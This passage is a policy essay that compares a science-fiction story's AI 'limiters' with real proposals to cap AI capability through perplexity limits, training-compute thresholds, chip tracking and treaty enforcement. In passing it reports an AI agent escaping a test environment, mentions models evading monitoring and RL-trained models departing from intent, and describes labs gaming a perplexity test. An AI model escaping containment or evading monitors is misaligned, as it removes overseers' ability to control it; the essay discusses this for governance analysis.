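Suppose the text has four words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Because lower perplexity is better, a cap on intelligence sets a minimum perplexity.

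The case for basing a limit on perplexity comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a huge body of text. This is plausible because predicting the last line of a proof is much easier for something that has followed the proof. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports perplexity scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models, which can solve open problems in mathematics. Perplexity can't go below 1, so these figures are presumably its logarithm, which researchers call the loss. Under the proposal, labs would keep to a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them.

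Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, answered on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which training strengthens whatever scores well on a set of tasks. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures, which show that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, another OpenAI model, but scores 137 on a general measure of capability against o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

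OpenAI's history supports Kaplan here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining, although they are almost three years apart. If labs had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have made most of the progress of those years. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure this effect in models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier, so a limit might at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading labs' private models. Those labs would also have more reason to improve their models in other ways if they couldn't improve pretraining.

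Kaplan's second drawback is that a lab can easily make its loss look worse without making the model any weaker. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". If the test contains a Z, one of the probabilities in the formula is zero, so the product is zero and the perplexity is infinite, which would rank the model as the least intelligent in the world. Any auditor would catch that trick, but there are subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is a trick at all.

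The third drawback is that labs would, Kaplan expects, put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

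These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but they don't show that a limit on it would be useless. Even slowing progress by less than half would be a large slowdown. Larsen and colleagues share several of the worries but would still welcome such a limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

### Limits on computation

The draft treaty limits the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP, used to train an AI. An inspector can estimate this number without judging how intelligent the model will be. The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The ceiling is low, since Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models but could not train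 new ones on that scale.

To verify this, governments would track AI chips. The treaty would ban clusters more powerful than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A secret project of that size, running at full capacity, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. An executive council would run the system, with the United States and China as its first members, each holding a veto. In an emergency, a technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

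A limit on computation weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a training run too small to need monitoring could produce what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. The treaty therefore also restricts research on better training methods, which its drafters admit is normally a bad idea. They are probably right that the ceiling wouldn't last without this restriction, but it makes the treaty far more intrusive than a limit on computation alone. As far as anyone explains UN2.1's law, it lets people research whatever they like and checks the machines.

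The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the treaty's ceiling, and crossing it is legal. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this level poses "systemic risk". The company behind such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the Commission can add smaller models or revise the threshold as technology changes. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market.

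In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that the EU and other governments were basing their laws on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods. The warning was only partly right, because pretraining has since improved quickly again, but computation remains a loose guide to capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the thresholds in eight treaty proposals, two of which would set the ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP, high enough to have allowed all of those models.

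### Restraining an AI or preventing it

Iso's limiters restrain AIs that already exist, while the treaty and a limit on perplexity are meant to stop anyone from making a more intelligent AI. This is the main difference between the story and the real proposals, and it changes who can break the law. Dakky becomes more intelligent when Touya removes a limiter, so the drone must already have had the extra ability. Under the treaty, the drone would have no extra ability to unlock. Touya would need a large cluster of chips, a great deal of electricity and a long time to work undetected.

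Scher and colleagues give a similar reason for acting early. Once someone has trained an AI that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control how AIs are run as well as how they are trained, which takes more invasive measures. UN2.1 is in this situation in the series, where the authorities have to deal with a drone in a child's bedroom.

Limiters do have some advantages, though. Taiyo can lift one within minutes when lives depend on it, whereas people under the treaty would have no stronger AI in reserve and would have to train one while the comet approached. Limiters might also catch an AI that becomes more intelligent after its makers have finished work on it, as Seven apparently did. The treaty defines a training run as a process that optimizes an AI's parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. If Seven grew by sharing thoughts with copies of itself,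 without any change to its parameters, that would not count as training.

Nobody has built a real intelligence limiter. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and restrict who can use them, but these measures control how a model uses its intelligence, not how much it has. A limit on computing speed comes closer, because it can slow down an AI that is already running. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include such a limit, one at 10¹⁹ operations per second and the other at 10²⁰. The lower limit is roughly the combined speed of ten thousand H100 chips, so it would hardly constrain a pet drone.

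A perplexity limit could also share a weakness of limiters. Larsen and colleagues point out that labs would keep discovering better training methods that the limit kept them from fully using. If someone stole the discoveries, or the limit loosened, capability could jump. UN3.0's repeal could cause such a jump faster, since every AI with limiters presumably has some ability that the limiters hold back.

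### What the story hides by not measuring intelligence

The story can leave UN2.1's test vague because any sensible test would separate Twelve from Seven. Real regulators would spend their time on cases like GPT-4.5 and o3, which two reasonable tests rank in opposite orders. They would also face companies that want to obey the letter of the law. Touya breaks the rule, but Deegle, the company that runs Anshin, would more likely hire people to build the most capable AI that still passes the test. The story can't show this because it never specifies a test.

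Altman and Brockman also want to limit AI relative to people, which requires a scale that works for both. Perplexity, which measures next-token prediction, is a poor one. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even quite small models beat people at this task. By that standard, AI passed people years ago, when it could barely do arithmetic. Perplexity can show that one model is ahead of another from the same lab, but not how far either is ahead of a person.

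### Developers who ignore the law

Iso is right that a limit can leave the people who obey it weaker than those who don't. OpenAI uses the same argument to support shared rules. It paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a test environment, and it says the pause hurt its competitive position. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) had already backed an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary.

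Under the treaty, a country that refuses to join first faces export controls and sanctions, and the response can escalate to disrupting its AI projects by other means. UN2.1's missile is a similar attempt at disruption, but it comes much too late, when the target can already disarm it. Stopping a project is easier before the AI exists, provided somebody knows about the project. The EU relies mainly on fines based on turnover, which would not affect John Doe because it has no turnover.

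John Doe also doesn't start from scratch. It has a backup of an AI from before the law, so much of the compute-intensive training is already done. Under the treaty, any further training of an AI that predates the agreement counts as post-training, which has a stricter ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. Educating Second Seven would therefore be illegal if it took more computation than that. Inspectors could have trouble detecting it, because they would be looking for chips that somebody had bought, and John Doe's computer grew by itself on a comet.
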